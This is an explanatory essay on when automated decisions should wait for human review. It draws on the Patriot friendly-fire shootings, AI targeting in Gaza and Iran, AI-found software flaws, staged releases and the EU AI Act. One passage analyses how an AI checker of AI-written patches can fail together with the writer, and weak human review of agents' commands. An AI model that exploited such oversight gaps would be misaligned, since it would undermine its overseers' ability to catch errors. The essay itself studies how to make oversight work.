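Friction pays when advice is wrong often enough. In the meal experiment it gained about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If w is the share of advice that is wrong, friction therefore increases the number of correct decisions only when

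19 × w > 5 × (1 − w)

which means that more than about 21% of the advice must be wrong. The AI in the experiment was wrong 25% of the time, which is why friction made almost no difference overall.

The insurer's system is wrong about 1% of the time. If the same figures applied, friction on 10,000 claims would lead reviewers to correct 19 of the 100 wrong recommendations but reject about 495 good ones. That would be worthwhile only if following a bad recommendation did more than 26 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. If the insurer used friction only on the riskiest 200 claims, and 50 of those recommendations were wrong, reviewers would correct nine or ten and reject seven or eight good ones. The number of good recommendations rejected is uncertain and could be zero, so these figures are only a guide. They suggest reserving friction for cases where the system is likely to be wrong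 or where a mistake would do serious harm.

People also need to be able to do the task themselves for a delay to help. Without AI, participants found the right ingredient in about half of the meals that the AI got wrong, so a delay could not have helped much with the rest.

Finally, if answering first lengthens a case from 39 seconds to 56, as it did with the alien puzzles, the insurer needs about 44% more reviewers to handle the same number of cases.

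## What can be done when a decision cannot wait for a person?

Pacing works only when a decision can wait, and sometimes the delay itself causes harm. A computer under an attacker's control keeps sending out stolen files while an analyst reads the alert, and a missile keeps flying while the people below confer. Even a careful, well-rested reviewer can't help if the right answer comes too late. This is the strongest objection to slowing machines down, and answering it requires comparing the harm a review would prevent with the harm the delay would cause.

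Suppose a program is about to act and a person could review the action first. Waiting is worthwhile when

p × q × H > D

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, q is the chance that the reviewer would catch a wrong one, H is the harm that remains after staff have undone what they can, and D is the average cost of waiting, including the reviewer's time.

In a hypothetical case, a security program warns that an attacker seems to control a company's server and is set to disconnect the server. One such warning in 20 is false, and reviewers catch 80% of the false ones. A 20-minute review costs £200 on average, mostly because real attacks spread in the meantime. If staff need a day to restore a wrongly disconnected server, at a cost of £10,000, a review saves £400 on average (5% × 80% × £10,000). That is more than the review costs, so the program should wait. If the program can reconnect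 the server automatically and the interruption costs only £500, a review saves just £20 on average, so the program should disconnect the server immediately.

The answer also depends on whether anybody reads the warning. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Reviewers who did no better would save £68 on each £10,000 disconnection, less than the £200 cost of the wait. That would not make it safe for the program to act alone. The company could improve the review or stop the program from disconnecting servers that are hard to restore.

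### Late answers and wrong answers

A slow decision can also be out of date by the time it is made. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) measures this problem in language models. It has eight scenarios, including a support call in which software must pause the recording while a customer reads out card details. In each scenario, the model receives 60 successive descriptions of the situation, along with the rules for deciding. Each answer applies until the next one arrives, and the score is the share of time for which the current answer is correct.

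OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on its lowest reasoning setting, gave the right decision 99.9% of the time when speed did not count. But it typically took 2.35 seconds to answer, so an outdated decision was in force 47% of the time and it scored 49.5%. Jev, a commercial model built for quick decisions, took 0.23 seconds. It was right only 62.4% of the time when speed did not count, but scored higher, at 58.5%. Jev lost most of its points to wrong decisions, which were in force 35% of the time.

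These scores average over situations that update as often as every half-second or as rarely as every eight seconds. With eight seconds between updates, Astra had the right decision in force 87.5% of the time and Jev 61.6%. The better model therefore depends on how quickly the situation changes. For a decision-maker who is always right but takes L seconds, the share of time with the right decision in force is

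1 − L / T

where T is the average time between changes in the right decision, provided that L is shorter than every such interval. By this formula, a person who needs 20 seconds in a situation that changes once a minute is out of date a third of the time.

Combining a fast model with a slower one worked best. The fast model's answer took effect at once and the slower model then corrected it, which raised the best pair's score to 69.5%. A late correction can do harm if it replaces a newer answer. Allowing such replacements cut one pair's accuracy from 56.7% to 49.4% when updates came every second, but made little difference when they came every two seconds.

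People could correct a machine's provisional actions in the same way, if those actions can be undone. The benchmark doesn't test this, because it involves no people and its scenarios are invented. It also counts every second equally, which is reasonable for a recording that can be paused a moment late, but not for a payment that can't be reversed.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Missile defence is one of the clearest cases for letting a machine act. The US Army's Patriot system has two modes. In one, it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in the other it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, concludes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that shooting down a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for direct human control. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened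 the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged that eight of these interceptions succeeded and that the ninth probably did.

Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. According to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, these were two of the 11 occasions on which US units fired.

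The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The Tornado did not answer the electronic request for identification, probably because of a power fault that its crew couldn't see. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the Patriot crew fired in what they believed was self-defence and that the US investigation found no negligence.

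The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would probably have saved the two men on board, but if the track had been a real missile, waiting might have killed the people at the battery.

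Many of the errors that led to the shooting came from decisions that did not have to be made in a minute. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types used worldwide, but the inquiry thought it should have covered only the known Iraqi threat. Training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The battery was operating without one set of identification codes and without its own communications equipment, which was still on its way from the US.

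The Defense Science Board also noted that real missiles were rare. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile, and Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million observations and the software mistook one in a million for a missile, it would have raised two false alarms. The board found the largely automatic procedure a "poor match" for these conditions, although a heavy missile attack would have required it. It recommended giving operators more control.

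After the Tornado was lost, commanders had already tried to add a pause by keeping the launchers on standby, so that the system could identify a target automatically but not fire until somebody had checked it. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. That order ended the pause. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18.

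The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because asking for permission often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested.

### Does planned targeting have the same urgency?

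Defenders must respond to an incoming missile before it hits, but an attacking army chooses many of its targets days or years ahead. Some targets move, and a chance to strike them may last only minutes. Even then, analysts can often establish beforehand who or what the target is, leaving only where it is and who is nearby to check at the last moment.

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's military was using an AI system called Lavender to identify people in Gaza for assassination (Fortune, 2024). Officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind the system's choices, according to a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024). One unnamed source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

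The Israeli military disputes this account. According to The Conversation, it says analysts must examine targets independently and verify that they meet the definitions in international law. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the military rejects "outright" the claim that its AI tools serve a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. The rule and the source's account could both be accurate, since some officers may skip an examination that the military requires. The 20-second figure is one person's description of their own practice, and the military has not published measured review times.

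If the account is right, a lack of time doesn't explain the hurried review. Checking 10,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 56 hours. Spending 30 minutes on each would take 5,000 hours, which 125 analysts could complete in a 40-hour week. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that hurried review probably has several causes, including pressure to produce targets, fatigue and a tendency to trust the machine.

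The US military used AI on a similar scale in Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who said that the military relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US and Israeli forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). This rate doesn't show how long people reviewed each target, because many people could check targets at the same time and could have started long before the war.

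### The school in Minab

A strike that day destroyed a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while a UN mission counted 157 deaths. The evidence for US responsibility is strong. Just Security describes video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the naval compound next to the school, and the US is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. But the US government has not publicly accepted blame. The Associated Press (2026) found in July that the Pentagon had not released its findings, and the Pentagon still had not released them by late November.

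Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. The US had classified the site as military years earlier. An analyst later noticed that it had changed, but the analyst's note did not reach the people choosing targets because the systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The unreleased review also mentioned cuts to staff working to prevent civilian harm, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).

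The role of AI is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who blamed the people who compile target lists. By September, US media reported that Pentagon investigators had also found excessive reliance on AI. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

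Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired US general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, but that is not a finding of the inquiry. Some of the accounts are compatible, since people may have left the record uncorrected and then relied on software to catch the mistake.

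Whatever part Maven played, the decision to target the school did not have to be made in a minute. Albergotti reports that the school would have been on a list compiled over decades, with another human check in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The site's classification had become outdated, much like the answers in Lin and Wang's benchmark, but over years instead of seconds. An expiry date on each classification would have forced somebody to look again. Checking fresh images of 1,000 sites for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts.

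Commanders can reply that a sudden, large attack gives the enemy less time to hide or strike back. This is a good reason to hurry against a mobile missile launcher but a weak one against a building, which can't move. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards. US and Israeli forces went on to strike 13,000 targets in the first month. Prompt checks on the first day's strikes could have exposed outdated records before the forces relied on similar ones.

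### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Software maintainers who leave a flaw unrepaired let attackers in, but a rushed repair, or patch, can break the systems it was meant to protect. AI has made finding flaws cheap. In the final of the US government's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, which allowed no human help, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software and patched 11 of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports an average cost of about $152 per task.

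In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. Withholding the model is a form of pacing that gives defenders more time, but the programme can also take up that time by uncovering more flaws for them to fix.

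A maintainer has to confirm that each reported flaw is real, judge how serious it is, and then write, test and release a patch. If a project receives 50 reports a week and can check 20, it has 300 unchecked reports after ten weeks. If one in 20 is serious, the backlog contains about 15 serious flaws. A cap on incoming reports would protect the maintainers' time but would not remove the flaws, which attackers with a similar model could also find. Reports that include a working demonstration and a tested repair would help more, because each would take less time to handle.

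Acting in a hurry can also cause problems. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) described failures within a single week at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. This supports a link between hurried patching and one outage, but not the claim that AI caused them all.

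When no person has time to check a patch, a second program can do it, but it may make the same mistakes as the program that wrote the patch. Suppose one model writes faulty patches 10% of the time and another misses 20% of faults. If their errors are unrelated, 2% of patches are faulty and pass the check. But suppose a tenth of the tasks are hard for both models. On those, the writer fails 55% of the time and the checker misses 65% of faults, while on the rest the figures are 5% and 15%. The averages across all tasks are still 10% and 20%, but about 4.3% of patches are now faulty and pass.

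Ghanem uses this kind of reasoning to argue that companies should measure whether two models fail together, rather than assume they fail independently because they come from different vendors. Where possible, he would check patches with tools that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as fixed tests or mathematical proofs. These tools cover only the properties somebody has specified, so a patch can pass every check and still do something nobody wanted.

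### Releasing updates in stages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which watches for attacks on Windows computers. The update crashed computers by making the software try to read a 21st value when only 20 existed. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing on restart before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

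CrowdStrike had a reason to release these smaller updates quickly, because they let its software recognise new kinds of attack. Customers could already stay on older versions of the main program, but that choice did not cover the smaller updates, which went to everyone at once. After the failure, the company began releasing those in stages too.

In a staged release, a company first installs an update on its own machines, then on perhaps 1% of its customers' machines, and then on larger groups. Software monitors crashes at each stage and stops the release if there are many more than normal, so nobody has to understand the fault before the release stops. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that failed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

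The first group to receive an update has to be large enough to reveal a fault. If the update crashes one machine in 1,000, a trial on 1,000 machines has a 63% chance of producing at least one crash, and a trial on 5,000 has a 99% chance. A fault that appears only after a week will not show up in a one-hour trial of any size.

While an update is being tried on a first group of machines, the rest go without protection. Suppose a company has a million customer machines and attackers are breaking into one unpatched machine in 10,000 every hour. A four-hour trial on 1% of the machines exposes the others to about 400 break-ins. If one update in 200 would crash every machine, the trial prevents about 4,950 crashes on average. The trial is worthwhile unless a break-in does more than about 12 times as much harm as a crash. For a flaw that attackers are using to steal medical records, the company might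 reasonably shorten the trial to half an hour.

### Setting limits in advance

Staged release is an example of what Ghanem calls an action envelope. An accountable person decides beforehand what a machine may do on its own and within what bounds. Actions inside the envelope should be reversible within a period the organisation can tolerate. The machine carries them out at once, and people check a sample afterwards. Any other action waits for approval or, if it can't wait, is not available to the machine.

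Ghanem sorts actions by how much harm they could do, how easily people can reverse them, how urgent they are, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could manipulate them. His examples come from software security.

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Ranking and merging alerts | The machine alone |
| Blocking a network address for a limited time | The machine at once, with checks on a sample afterwards |
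| Isolating a live server | The machine at once if automatic restoration has passed a test, otherwise a person |
| Changing the code that checks passwords | A person, who forms a view before seeing the machine's recommendation |
| Changing the envelope | The accountable person |

The main advantage is that people do their thinking when they have time for it. Someone can spend a week deciding which servers a program may disconnect, then let it act in a second. A simple envelope would let the insurer's system pay small claims but never refuse one. Anthropic's automated permission checks for coding agents also let routine actions go ahead without anyone approving them, but a model judges the riskier ones as they arise.

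The hardest test for an envelope is a case its author did not foresee. Many small actions can add up to a large one, as they did at Knight Capital, so the insurer would also need a daily limit on total payments. Reversing an action may not undo the harm it did to people. A program can reconnect a hospital server in seconds, but it can't undo the harm to a patient whose doctors lost access to the records during surgery. An attacker might also imitate a company's customers so that the company's defences block the real ones.

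Limits also go out of date, as when Citigroup loosened a trading control during the turbulence of March 2020 and left it that way. Ghanem proposes recording who loosens a limit, which makes somebody answerable for the change but doesn't prompt anyone to reverse it. If the looser limit had an expiry date, the old limit would return unless somebody renewed the new one.

Ghanem's detailed criteria are also less strict than his definition of the rule. He defines an action inside the envelope by its reversibility, but his criteria also let a machine take an urgent, irreversible action if a good independent check exists. Such an exception is tempting in missile defence, where nobody can undo a launch but barring the machine from every urgent launch would leave people undefended in a heavy attack. Ghanem limits his framework to software for this reason and says that physical systems need separate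 treatment. For Patriot, the limits would have to allow some risk of a wrong launch but keep it small, for example by defining hostile missiles more narrowly and protecting routes for friendly aircraft.

Nobody has yet tested the framework as a whole. Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions, checking a sample of them inside a well-designed envelope will catch more errors than asking people to approve every one. The poor results of Anthropic's testers make this plausible but don't show how well sampling would work.

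### Would an envelope satisfy the EU's oversight rule?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when something is going wrong, override the system's output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

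The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover Maven or Patriot. It also does not treat every automated decision as high-risk. Its high-risk list includes setting prices for life and health insurance, for example, but has no entry for handling claims.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An action envelope could therefore form part of a lawful design, but somebody would still have to watch for cases that nobody anticipated when the limits were set, and have the means to intervene.

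Stopping a system can't undo harm it has already done, so a stop button is more useful the sooner someone presses it. Ghanem recommends regular drills to measure how quickly staff can do this. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. If those losses had built up evenly, staff who had practised disconnecting the router within five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.
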